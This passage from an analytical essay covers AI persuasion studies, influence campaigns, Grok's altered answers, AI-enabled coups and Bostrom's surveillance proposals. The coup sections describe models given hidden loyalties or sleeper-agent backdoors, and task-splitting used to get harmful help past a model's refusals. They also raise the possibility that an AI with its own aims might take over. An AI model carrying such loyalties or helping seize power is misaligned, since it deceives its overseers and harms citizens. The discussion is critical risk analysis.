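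The fourth experiment measured donations. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. After the conversation, each participant could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised the average donation 21.3 pence above the control group's, and the canvassers raised it 6.6 pence. People may be harder to persuade when more than a pound is at stake.

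Most of these effects faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues collected new ratings from 2,782 people. AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In a second donation test, about four and a half months after the first, neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect.

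### What a hidden campaign would have to do first

The participants in these experiments had volunteered to talk and were paid about £12 an hour. A hidden campaign has to find its audience, get past the platforms' checks and hold strangers' attention without paying them. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the reach of online content varies far more than its persuasiveness. Their experiments guaranteed an audience, so they can't show whether a campaign would get one. The experiments also didn't include a rival trying to change people's minds back, as an election would.

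Secrecy could also take away AI's main advantage, because a fake account that answers a stranger with 300 words in under a second doesn't look much like a person. To pass as human, the account would have to write less and more slowly, and under those limits AI did no better than a coached debater. Such accounts would still be very useful to a state, which could run thousands of them at once for far less than hiring debaters would cost.

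The campaign in Anthropic's report that most resembles the experiments impersonated an activist its targets knew, so it did not have to approach them as a stranger. Anthropic linked it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. An AI agent read about 8,400 of the activist's Telegram posts, copied his style and held live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, they did not realize they were talking to an AI-assisted account. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only conversations between strangers, so a message that seems to come from a friend might be more persuasive than their results suggest. Anthropic does not report whether any of the contacts changed their minds.

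### How far known campaigns spread

AI companies usually rate a campaign on the six-category Breakout Scale, which measures how far the content spread but not whether anyone believed it. Category One covers content that stays within one community on one platform. Mainstream media coverage puts a campaign in Category Four, amplification by prominent people in Category Five, and a policy response or a call for violence in Category Six.

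The table combines Anthropic's cases with three sets of findings from OpenAI. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two Chinese campaigns, and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers a fake research institute. OpenAI's report of 8 October describes one Russian and one Iranian operation, and Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda* gives their ratings.

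| Campaign | What the operators produced or ran | Evidence of reach | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-government posts in Kenya | Tweets in batches of 50 | Stayed among fake accounts and local influencers | 1 |
| Chinese campaigns on US technology policy | Short comments and cartoons | Little or no engagement with most posts | 1 |
| A French advertising agency's fake newsrooms | At least 8,913 articles on about 70 websites | Little engagement | 2 |
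| A Turkish company's election platform in Malaysia | About 1,000 fake accounts | Millions of views by the platform's own unverified count | 2 |
| The Russian-promoted "International Burke Institute" | Posts promoting a website of mostly copied research | Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each | Low 3 |
| An Emirati campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | About 300 fake influencer accounts | Activity on several platforms | 3 |
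| A Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Daily radio and news content | FM radio and local news outlets | 4 |
| Iranian fake journalists | Nearly 100 published articles | About a dozen news outlets | 4 |
| A Russian operation in Latin America | A fake think tank and forged documents | Public comments by politicians | 5 |

The French agency wrote thousands of articles in about 20 languages, but hardly anyone seems to have read them. The Russian operator in the Central African Republic did much better because a radio station with existing listeners carried the material. Even before these cases, large networks of fake sites had struggled to find readers. One was Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that had also experimented with AI. CyberScoop reported that Meta called it the most persistent campaign of its kind since 2017, but found little sign that real users of Meta's platforms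 were amplifying fake news outlets linked to it.

The Latin American operation was the first OpenAI had placed in Category Five. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operators said they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into organizing activities about Ukraine. The activities featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported one event, a Polish outlet picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested barring Bandera's supporters from entering the country.

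The operation that spread furthest relied more on impersonation and unwitting employees than on AI. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, and AI-generated fakes were a minority of their work. They also ran a think tank whose local staff apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, notes that much of the think tank's published material seems to have been the employees' own research.

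The operators' own reports are poor evidence of success. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, the operators asked ChatGPT to help find incidents they could take credit for, even ones they had not been involved in. OpenAI could not corroborate all of their claims and did not identify who ultimately ran the operation. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* adds that internal reports appeared to inflate the campaigns' effectiveness with misleading calculations.

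AI companies can have their own interests in exposing influence operations. One of the Chinese campaigns blamed data centres for rising electricity prices, and accounts connected to the other claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI calls the claims about user data entirely false and has an obvious reason to expose both campaigns. But it also reported that neither seemed to have gained much real engagement, which makes it less likely that it was exaggerating the threat.

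Reach is a poor measure of operations aimed at small audiences, because persuading a few dozen diplomats might matter more than showing a post to a million people who scroll past it. The Emirati operator profiled 18 members of the European Parliament and journalists, and wrote testimony for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council under the name of a real Sudanese rights group. Neither speech was to mention the United Arab Emirates. Anthropic's summary describes the testimony as delivered, but its account of the case does not confirm that it reached its audience.

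### A Russian propaganda site, stage by stage

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) offers a way to judge how likely people are to use an AI system for a particular malicious purpose. Researchers first ask whether the system could plausibly do the task. They then measure its performance, including quality, reliability, cost and improvement over other methods. Finally, they look for evidence that real actors have used it for that purpose.

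Independent researchers compared articles that DCWeekly, a news site with ties to Russia, published before and after it adopted generative AI.

Plausibility is the easiest stage to settle. Researchers had warned since at least 2019 that language models could write fake news, and a propagandist could test this by asking a model for an article.

*Generative propaganda* (2025), by Morgan Wack of Clemson University and colleagues, examined nearly 23,000 articles and found that the site doubled its output, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*, and covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, the AI-assisted articles were as persuasive as the earlier ones.

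AI therefore seems to have helped the site write more without making its articles less convincing. The comparison over time doesn't fully separate the effect of AI from other changes at the site, such as to its budget. The survey also measured the reactions of people who had been given an article to read, so it has the same problem as Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

In December 2023, journalists at the BBC and researchers at Clemson exposed DCWeekly, a site that used AI, as part of a Russian-backed propaganda network. But Goldstein and Sastry warn that behaviour people are trying to hide is hard to observe, so one exposed site is weak evidence of how common the practice is.

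The result depends on how one defines the malicious purpose. If it is to produce slanted articles, DCWeekly passes all three stages, and other state propagandists probably do too. If it is to change how Americans vote, the case provides no evidence that the site succeeded. The framework estimates how likely people are to use a system, not how much harm they will do with it. Goldstein, quoted by Hanks in The Debrief, cautioned against assuming that a campaign is effective because it uses AI.

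### When a company owns the channel

A company with a popular chatbot can reach an audience without fake accounts. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, including about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that these companies could influence a political contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. This would be true even if every party had equal access to the best models.

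In the election with a lead of 100,000 votes, a chatbot that six million voters consulted could change the result by persuading 1% of them to switch. The 1% is invented, and a slanted answer may have less effect than a conversation designed to persuade. But the company would already have an audience, which most of the operators in the table never found.

Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into his social network X, gave altered political answers several times in 2025. In February, users discovered that Grok's standing instructions, called its system prompt, included one to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change without asking, and the company reversed it.

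On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and violated the company's policies. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and monitor its answers around the clock.

In July, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI apologized and said that a faulty update had made Grok echo extremist posts by X users for 16 hours. One of the instructions involved told Grok not to be afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Users also noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's views before answering controversial questions. xAI said that the model could identify its maker and was searching for what the company or Musk might have said. xAI then changed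 the instructions.

By xAI's account, the company did not set out to mislead anyone in any of these cases, though outsiders can't easily check this. Even if the account is true, a single employee in each of the February and May episodes was able to change what a widely used chatbot told the public about a political subject. Requiring a second employee's approval would help against a rogue employee, but not against an owner who wanted the change.

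Musk has also openly demanded different answers from Grok. The New York Times reported in September 2025 that he had called one of its replies "idiotic" and promised to fix it. The reply had named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilization. The next day, Grok named low birth rates. An owner may be entitled to give his product a point of view, especially if he discloses it. Telling users that the chatbot is neutral while tilting its answers to help a candidate would be closer to misuse.

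Users caught these changes quickly because the answers were so strange. They would have more trouble noticing a chatbot that left out one good argument each time someone asked about a tax or a candidate. Published system prompts would reveal such an instruction, but a company could get the same result through training.

Competition offers some protection, since people can compare chatbots or switch between them. A government can weaken that protection by giving every company the same orders. China's 2023 rules, for example, require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values".

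### Severity

Influence operations alone are less likely to cause civilizational devastation than AI in weapons programmes or repression, because someone else would have to supply the means of destruction. Most of the exposed campaigns also found little audience, and even when an audience was guaranteed, about 85% of AI's effect on attitudes faded within months.

The same weaknesses would matter less to someone trying to seize power. He might need soldiers and officials to hesitate for only two days, so the effect would not have to last. He might also need to deceive only a few people. The Russian operator in the Central African Republic forged communications from the Ministry of Defence and the gendarmerie, and a similar forgery could confuse a garrison during a coup without changing anyone's political views. If he controlled a popular chatbot, he could use it to tell millions of people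 that the takeover was lawful while they were still deciding whether to resist.

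## Using AI to seize and keep power

A forged message can make people hesitate during a coup, but the plotters still need others to occupy ministries, arrest opponents and keep the electricity on, and those people can refuse. Some researchers fear that AI could do enough of this work for a very small group to take over a country and hold power much longer than past dictators did.

### Catastrophe without mass death

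If a small group took control of every government in the world without killing anyone, and the economy then grew faster than before, the takeover would fall far below Bostrom's threshold, which is based on deaths and lost output.

Billions of people would still have lost any say in how they are governed. In the long run, the greater harm might be that nobody could correct the regime's mistakes. In 1800, most of the world's empires allowed slavery. A world government able to make that year's laws permanent might have kept slavery forever, however rich everyone else became. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* says an endless dystopia could be as bad as extinction, and the existential-risk version of Bostrom's hypothesis could include such a dystopia.

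Deaths are also a poor measure of how firmly a regime holds power. In his 2008 book chapter *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan writes that brutal twentieth-century governments, including those of Russia, Germany and China, killed over 100 million civilians. That is about 4% of the world's population in 1950, well below Bostrom's 15%. Caplan argues that these governments needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power, and used most of it to try to turn ordinary people into willing servants. A regime that wanted only to stay in power could kill far fewer people and last longer.

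### The argument from cooperation

The main argument that AI makes such a regime more likely has three premises:

1. Rulers need the cooperation of soldiers, officials and workers.
2. AI could replace that cooperation.
3. Refusal by soldiers, officials and workers would then no longer stop a ruler.

There is good evidence that rulers need cooperation. The coup against Gorbachev in August 1991 collapsed within three days, after an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament. When South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law in December 2024, lawmakers got into the National Assembly and voted down the declaration within hours. The court that later removed him partly credited soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

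But refusal often fails, because enough other people obey. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. He went to prison, and his army marched without him. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne count nearly 500 coup attempts since 1950, about half of which succeeded. Refusal works best when an order is plainly illegal and the people who receive it expect the plotters to lose. It threatens a dictator who is already in control much less, so South Koreans would lose more than North Koreans if refusal stopped working.

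Plotters also need the people they involve to keep quiet. If a plot needs 20 officers, and each has a 5% chance of giving it away, the chance that it stays secret is about 36%. With three officers, it is about 86%. AI could therefore help plotters even if it replaced only the people they would otherwise have to tell.

AI can already do much of the work of officials, as it did for the Chinese religious affairs desk. Soldiers are harder to replace. The models in Anthropic's drone tests usually missed even in simulation, and real drones need people to load, repair and guard them. Replacing most workers would probably come last, because it would take robots that can do physical jobs cheaply and reliably.

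A coup plotter could benefit from AI without replacing everyone. Suppose a coup needs ten military units to obey, and each has a 90% chance of doing so, independently of the others. The chance that all ten obey is about 35%. If eight of the units are replaced with AI systems that each obey 99% of the time, that chance rises to about 75%.

The ruler would still depend on the technicians who keep the systems running. There would be fewer of them than there are soldiers, and he could pay them well and choose them for their loyalty. But each would have more opportunity for sabotage than an ordinary soldier.

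Whether refusal remains a check also depends on whether the AI systems themselves would refuse. If all eight automated units run the same model, they will probably all obey or all refuse. If the model has an even chance of refusing an unlawful order, the coup's chance of success falls from 75% to about 40%. A model trained to reject such orders could therefore protect a country about as well as its soldiers do, but its developers would decide whether to train it that way.

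A plotter could also test the model in simulations until he knew what it would do, whereas a general who asks his officers whether they would support a coup may end up in prison. The plotter could split the plan into innocent-looking tasks, as the Iranian malware developer did with Claude.

Workers have power over a government that needs their labour and taxes, because it can't ignore a general strike. In his January 2026 essay, Amodei argues that democracy ultimately depends on the economy's need for the population as a whole, and that the social contract may fail if that need disappears. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi expects the foundations of democracy to fail by default, because states would no longer need their people for new ideas, economic growth or military strength.

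Oil provides a rough comparison. Many political scientists think governments that live on oil revenue face less pressure to become democratic because they depend less on taxes, though others dispute this. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one. A government that no longer needs its people has one less reason to treat them well, though it may still do so.

### Three routes to a coup

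Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar applied this argument to coups in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report for the research organization Forethought. They focus mainly on future AI that outperforms the best human experts at skills such as weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking. They think a handful of people, or even one person, could use such AI to take power, including in an established democracy. They describe three ways AI would make this easier, which could work together.

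One way to seize power with AI is to build a workforce of AI systems that openly obey a single leader. A head of government could do this through ordinary procurement, by having the army and ministries replace staff with systems that put his instructions above the law. He could defend each purchase as modernization and say that a military chain of command needs systems that follow orders. American officers swear to support the Constitution, not the president, but nobody would have required a similar commitment from the AI systems. Once enough of them were in place, he could ignore a court ruling or cancel an election.

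The head of an AI company could replace researchers and security staff in the same way, which would remove the employees most likely to notice and report a plot. This would give him control of the company but not of a country. Davidson and colleagues consider whether such a company could build its own military if AI and robots let it expand industry very quickly. The company would need factories and raw materials, so an attentive government would have a good chance of noticing.

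Another route is to give an AI system a hidden loyalty, so that it seems to serve its users but is secretly built to advance someone else's interests. Leaders of AI companies are in the best position to do this because they control how models are trained. If an army bought such a model and its tests missed the loyalty, the company's leaders might control part of the army without recruiting any soldiers. AI systems also help build later systems, so a hidden loyalty might be passed on to them.

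A head of government who wanted to use AI to seize or keep power would usually need help from a developer, and might get it through pressure, payment or a state-run project. But the leader would have to trust the engineers, who could make the system loyal to themselves instead.

Some of this is technically plausible. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to have simple hidden behaviours that survived standard safety training. But keeping a simple behaviour is much easier than secretly pursuing a person's interests for years, in situations nobody foresaw. Companies also struggle to get predictable political answers from their models, as Musk's public complaints about Grok suggest.

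The last route is exclusive access to the most capable systems. A company's senior staff can use a new model before any customer can. Suppose the closest competitor is three months behind, and the leading company's AI speeds up its own research tenfold. In those three months, the leader would make as much progress as it would have made in 30 months at its earlier pace. A few executives could use the resulting AI to find weaknesses in other organizations' computers or plan several steps ahead of regulators. The tenfold figure is hypothetical, and a shortage of chips or slow experiments could keep the real speedup much lower.

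A head of government could get exclusive access to an AI system through a secret programme or a contract that shuts out other users. His office might then have far better legal and strategic advice than the legislature, the courts or the opposition. He might gradually weaken each of them through steps that looked lawful, so soldiers might never face a clear moment when they had to decide whether to obey him.

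A president has soldiers and legal authority but usually depends on companies for the best AI. Those companies have no army, so a president and a company could achieve more together than either could alone. If they distrust each other, each partly limits what the other can do. For example, Anthropic refused to let the US defence department use Claude for two purposes, but the department remained free to seek other suppliers.

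### Amodei's account of misuse for seizing power

Amodei asks readers to imagine 50 million people in a data centre, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, all following one actor's instructions. He worries most about four uses. Autonomous drones could defeat armies and follow individual citizens. Surveillance could identify people who disagree with the government even if they never say so. Propaganda could adapt to each person over months or years. AI could act as a strategist, which he calls a "virtual Bismarck".

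He explains in a footnote why he worries about large actors here but small ones when the danger is destruction. Seizing power requires becoming stronger than everyone else, so the strongest actors are the most dangerous. An attacker needs little power to destroy something that is hard to defend, so in that case the danger comes from the most numerous actors.

Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, then democracies that are competitive in AI, then non-democratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him admitting that it is "somewhat awkward" for the head of an AI company to name AI companies as a risk. He points out that they control large data centres, know the most about using their models, and in some cases reach hundreds of millions of people. They lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, but he thinks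 they could use their products to brainwash their customers. The persuasion experiments so far give limited support to this claim, because most of the effects faded within months.

A month later, Amodei said on a podcast that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power in AI companies, according to Fortune (2026). He said it had happened "almost by accident".

Zvi found it curious that Amodei ranked AI companies only fourth, behind the other autocracies. Amodei's reason is that much of what a company would have to do would be illegal or at least very suspicious. This is a good reason to think a company could not secretly build an army, but it is less convincing for hidden loyalties, which work only if nobody becomes suspicious. If the ranking depended only on who has access to the best AI, companies would come first.

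Other critics object that Amodei sets different rules for using AI at home and against autocracies. The Decoder notes that he rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda but considers the same tools legitimate against autocracies. A government that builds such tools for use abroad could later turn them on its own citizens. Amodei recognizes this danger and compares democracies to an immune system that may attack the body it protects. He still wants democracies to have stronger military AI than their adversaries because he sees no other way to stop them.

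His ranking also combines a government's treatment of its own people with the threat it poses to other countries. He acknowledges that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of their government's AI-enabled repression. But repression at home does not show that a government would use AI to conquer other countries, because that depends on its foreign policy. Zvi thinks the United States is the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on other nations.

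UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* criticizes Amodei for treating the race between AI companies as beyond anyone's control when leaders like him have chosen to take part in it. Amodei has a commercial interest in some of his conclusions. Anthropic argues in a policy paper that if authoritarian states take the lead, the best models will "enable automated repression at scale". Both he and the company oppose the United States helping China catch up, and keeping American chips out of China would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. The argument could still be right, but readers have good reason to look for support from people who don't stand to gain from it.

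### Keeping power after taking it

A ruler may need only a few days of obedience or confusion to take power, but entrenchment, which means making that power very hard to reverse, requires him or his successors to survive every later challenge.

Suppose a regime has a 2% chance of falling each year. It has about a 36% chance of lasting 50 years and about a two in a billion chance of lasting 1,000. If AI cut the annual risk to a third of that level, the chance of lasting 50 years would double to about 72%, which would be terrible for the people living under the regime. The chance of lasting 1,000 years would still be only about 0.1%. The annual risk would have to fall to about 0.07% for the regime to have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years.

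Caplan asks whether totalitarian governments fell quickly because they are inherently short-lived or because the world was lucky. In extracts published by Econlib (2005), he calls succession "the key to longevity". A founder may be ruthless enough to crush any opposition, but his successors may not be. According to a reader's summary in *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, a discussion on his blog, Caplan applies this to the Soviet Union, where rulers after Stalin gradually lost their nerve until the system collapsed under Gorbachev.

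Outside competition makes succession harder for totalitarian states. They can't isolate their future leaders completely without falling dangerously far behind their rivals, but leaders who learn about freer and richer countries may stop believing in the system they are supposed to defend. North Korea has mostly avoided this problem so far by passing power down one family for three generations. Its leaders know about the outside world, so exposure alone doesn't always bring reform.

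| What ended or weakened past regimes | How AI might make it less dangerous to the ruler | What would still threaten him |
|---|---|---|
| Defeat in war | Better weapons and planning than his rivals have | Rivals with similar AI or secure nuclear weapons |
| The ruler's death | AI systems that continue to enforce his instructions, or medical advances that let him live longer | Accidents, murder and disputes over who controls the systems |
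| Successors who lose their nerve | Closer checks on possible heirs, and AI officials who don't develop doubts | Heirs who hide their opinions until they have power |
| Comparison with freer countries | Research and technology produced at home, with better censorship | News that reaches the leaders themselves |

Of the causes of a regime's collapse, succession is the one AI seems most likely to weaken. Soviet leaders after Stalin inherited a system of repression run by people, whose beliefs changed over time. An AI system can run unchanged for as long as someone maintains its computers. But an heir with full control over the system could order it to stop, much as Gorbachev relaxed Soviet censorship. To prevent this, the founder would have to make his instructions impossible to change. That would also stop him from correcting his own mistakes, so a cautious ruler might not do it.

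AI could also reduce the disadvantages of isolation. A closed country with very capable AI might keep up with its rivals without sending students abroad or inviting foreign experts in. It would probably still need a model trained on a great deal of foreign writing, which would contain many of the ideas the regime wanted to keep out.

Under a world government, no other state could defeat a totalitarian regime, and there would be no freer countries to compare it with. Caplan therefore warns against creating a world government to deal with other global risks. He put the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more at 5% (Econlib (2008)). Spread evenly over the first thousand years, this is about one chance in 20,000 each year. He admitted that the estimate involved guesswork, and he made it long before current AI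 systems existed.

Autocracies might entrench themselves even without a single world government. Amodei fears a world split into rival autocracies, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Even if no power could defeat the others, each could repress its own people, who would have no powerful AI themselves. If none of the countries were free, their leaders would also have no better system to compare with theirs.

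### What stands in the way

If several companies and countries have similar AI, the others' systems will be an obstacle to any one that tries to seize power. Chhabra (2025) testified to the US Senate that the United States led at the frontier, but that China lagged meaningfully only in computing power, above all in making advanced chips at home. He added that Chinese companies also train models on the outputs of other models, a technique called distillation. A group that seized power in the United States would therefore face a strong foreign competitor.

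Amodei replies that whoever leads in AI might pull further ahead, because each generation of AI can help build the next. Foreign rivals also do more to prevent world conquest than to stop a coup at home. Other governments have often tolerated dictators or traded with them, and a dictator who takes over a nuclear-armed state also gains a nuclear deterrent against invasion.

The spread of similar models helps the opposition as well. Anyone can download Kimi K3, for example, and use it to find weaknesses in a government's software or fact-check its propaganda. But a group that can run a million copies of a model is stronger than one that can run only a hundred copies of the same model. Widely available models also help rulers who could never have trained their own.

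A new dictator might also lose access to the supply chain for chips. The most advanced chips depend on American designs, Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) concludes that no democracy, "not even the United States", can build the world's AI infrastructure alone. Losing access would matter little during a coup, because the plotters could use chips they already had, but it could matter a great deal over the following decade, when those chips wore out or rivals moved ahead. A regime that controlled the whole supply chain would not face this problem.

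The plotters would also have to trust their AI. A ruler who replaces his soldiers and officials with AI removes people who could have restrained the AI as well as him. If the AI had aims of its own, this might help it take over. A careful ruler might therefore keep many humans in place, and some of them could still refuse his orders.

No known coup has depended on AI, and AI has not entrenched any regime for generations. Most of the evidence concerns governments that were already in power. Mali's military rulers, for example, took over in coups in 2020 and 2021, before their intelligence service got the surveillance platform that was built with Claude's help. Beraja and colleagues' findings on protests in China suggest that AI can help an established government prevent unrest. The findings do not show how much longer the government will last, and they provide little evidence on whether someone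 outside it could use AI to replace it.

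## Remedies for harm by states and companies

Bostrom's main remedy for Type-1 vulnerabilities, where destruction is easy, is preventive policing good enough to stop every attacker in time, which he thinks would take near-total surveillance. But governments already use surveillance to find critics and prevent unrest, so this remedy would also strengthen the actors who misuse AI in other ways.

In a 2023 interview with UnHerd, Bostrom warned that AI could estimate what each citizen thinks of the government and tailor persuasive messages to each one. A sufficiently powerful regime might use such tools to make itself "immune to overthrow".

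### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom illustrates preventive policing with a thought experiment he calls the "High-tech Panopticon". The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch any inmate. In Bostrom's scenario, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in every direction. The tag sends encrypted video and sound to the cloud, where AI classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby.

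If the software detects something suspicious, it passes the recording to a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station. The officer can ask the wearer to explain or to provide a better view, or can send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Police may arrest the few people who ignore repeated warnings. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can watch them, which includes most buildings and vehicles. Encrypted messaging would not protect people, because the cameras would see what they type.

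The system has some privacy protections. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until they are needed for an investigation, and both software and human overseers monitor the officers. Bostrom chose the tag's Orwellian name to remind readers of all the ways a government could use such a system.

The system has to be this intrusive because it must stop nearly every attacker. If one person in a million would use a weapon of mass destruction, a world of 7.7 billion people contains 7,700 potential attackers. In the bio-doom scenario, one successful attack is enough to destroy civilization. If the police had a 99.9% chance of stopping each attacker, independently of the others, their chance of stopping all 7,700 would be about one in 2,200. For a 95% chance of stopping them all, they would need about a 99.9993% chance of stopping each one. In the easy nukes scenario, civilization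 might survive even if the police stopped only 99% of attackers and 77 cities were destroyed.

A ruler who wants to suppress opposition needs far less reliability than this. If he misses one critic in a hundred, he can still jail the other 99 and frighten the one he missed. A government could therefore build a system that failed to protect anyone from a pathogen but worked well for repression.

### What it would cost

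Bostrom calculates that if the Panopticon cost about 140 dollars per person per year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of world GDP. Whether this is right depends on how one measures GDP. Market exchange rates convert each country's output into dollars at the going rate, while purchasing power parity also adjusts for lower prices in poor countries. The table uses rounded figures for world output.

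| Year | World population | Cost at 140 dollars each | Share of GDP at market rates | Share of GDP at purchasing power parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 7.7 billion | 1.08 trillion dollars | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| 2025 | 8.2 billion | 1.15 trillion dollars | 1.0% | 0.6% |

Bostrom's figure was correct only at purchasing power parity when he published it. World output has since grown enough that the cost is now about 1% of it at market rates, though inflation would probably have raised the price of each tag too.

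Bostrom assumes that the price might fall to 140 dollars as cameras, data storage and computing get cheaper, but he does not estimate what the system would cost. The 140 dollars comes to 38 cents a day, or about 2.4 cents for each of 16 waking hours, to cover the tag, the data connection, the analysis and the staff.

The cost of staff would depend on how often the software raises an alarm. If it flagged each person once a month and an officer spent five minutes on each alarm, monitoring the world's 2019 population would take about 5 million full-time officers. Paying them 10,000 dollars each would use about 5% of the budget. If it flagged each person once a day, the work would take about 156 million officers, and their wages alone would exceed the budget.

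Poor countries would also find the system harder to afford. In Mali, where annual output is roughly 1,000 dollars per person, spending 140 dollars per person a year would take about 14% of GDP. Rich countries would probably have to finance the system in poor ones, and might expect a say in what it was used to detect. Bostrom suggests that the system might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime. A ruler who wanted to monitor only his opponents could avoid most of the expense by tagging a million people, for 140 million dollars a year.

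### Turnkey totalitarianism

Bostrom argues that the vulnerable world hypothesis provides one reason for stronger surveillance, and that the strength of this reason depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true. He does not judge whether it outweighs the reasons against, or conclude that anyone should build the Panopticon. He acknowledges, for example, that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority persecute people with unpopular beliefs, and make everyone more guarded and conventional.

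A government that waits until a dangerous technology appears may not have time to build a surveillance system against it. Bostrom expects such a system to take many years to build, and the warning might come only hours or days before the first attack. A government could instead build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government would only have to turn the key. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who warns about compulsory cameras in homes that the police could activate only with a warrant. Officials might respect the rule for years, but the cameras would be hard to remove and very useful to anyone who later wanted to abuse them.

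Bostrom suggests "structured transparency" as a safeguard. A surveillance system would work only if several independent parties gave permission, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision. Engineers could enforce the permission requirement by splitting a decryption key among the parties, so that none of them could read the recordings alone.

Suppose each keyholder independently has a 10% chance of giving in to an improper request and a 95% chance of approving a proper one.

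| Who must approve | Chance that an improper request succeeds | Chance that a proper request succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One keyholder | 10% | 95% |
| Any three of five | 0.9% | 99.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 77% |

Requiring three of five keyholders to agree would be better in both respects than relying on one. But the figures assume that the keyholders decide independently, and a president who appointed all five could make them vote the same way. If they did, the chance that an improper request succeeded would be 10% again. And if the police had only minutes to stop an attack, the keyholders would have little time to think.

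Splitting the key doesn't control what the software treats as suspicious. A government that could change those criteria could redirect the system from people assembling bombs to people organizing a strike, and each request might still look proper. Bostrom's argument supports suppressing only acts that a very large majority strongly opposes. If 10% of the population criticized the government, criticism would not meet this test, but someone would still have to prevent officials from adding it to the criteria.

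Bostrom thinks there might be no fundamental technical barrier to a system that is both effective and somewhat resistant to abuse, but he leaves open how likely anyone is to build one. Even a system that worked as intended might lead other governments to build copies without the safeguards. But a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a much worse one begun in panic after an attack.

Nielsen has a similar idea, which he calls "provably beneficial surveillance". It would combine mathematical guarantees with strong practical safeguards, to suppress catastrophic risks while leaving people at least as free as they are now. Most existing surveillance has had little outside oversight or competition, and Nielsen finds this encouraging because it means designers have hardly tried these methods. He is also surprised that Apple, which knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about most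 citizens, has done so little harm with the information. But unlike a government that makes everyone wear a tag, Apple can't jail its customers and loses money if they leave.

### The critics and their replies

Surveillance could create some of the attackers it is supposed to catch. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that totalitarian rule radicalizes people and so enlarges the apocalyptic residual. He names the effect after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. He fears a vicious circle in which stronger surveillance leads to creeping totalitarianism, which radicalizes more people and so increases the need for surveillance.

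A novel can't show how large this effect is. If police stopped 99% of attackers, the number of would-be attackers would have to grow a hundredfold before more got through than would have without surveillance. If police stopped only half, the number would only have to double. The objection is therefore stronger against the partial systems that governments can build than against the nearly perfect one that Bostrom imagines.

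Ćirković would rather identify dangerous technologies before anyone invents them. He proposes mapping possible technologies and the connections between them, so that researchers could avoid the most dangerous ones. This would reduce the need to police everyone afterwards, but a military laboratory could also use a good map to find dangerous technologies to develop.

In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) object to how such arguments use the word "humanity". Anyone who claims to protect humanity has to decide whose interests count, and they fear that a global security elite would end up protecting existing hierarchies. They also distinguish direct, looming threats from risks, which may be uncertain and distant. Measures against risks therefore have no obvious stopping point. They see Bostrom's hypothesis as the most dramatic example of where uncritical thinking about security can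 lead.

Ćirković replies that they have misunderstood Bostrom, whose proposed measures become more intrusive only in proportion to the danger. This seems a fair reading of Bostrom. In practice, however, the officials who judged the size of the danger would often gain power by exaggerating it.

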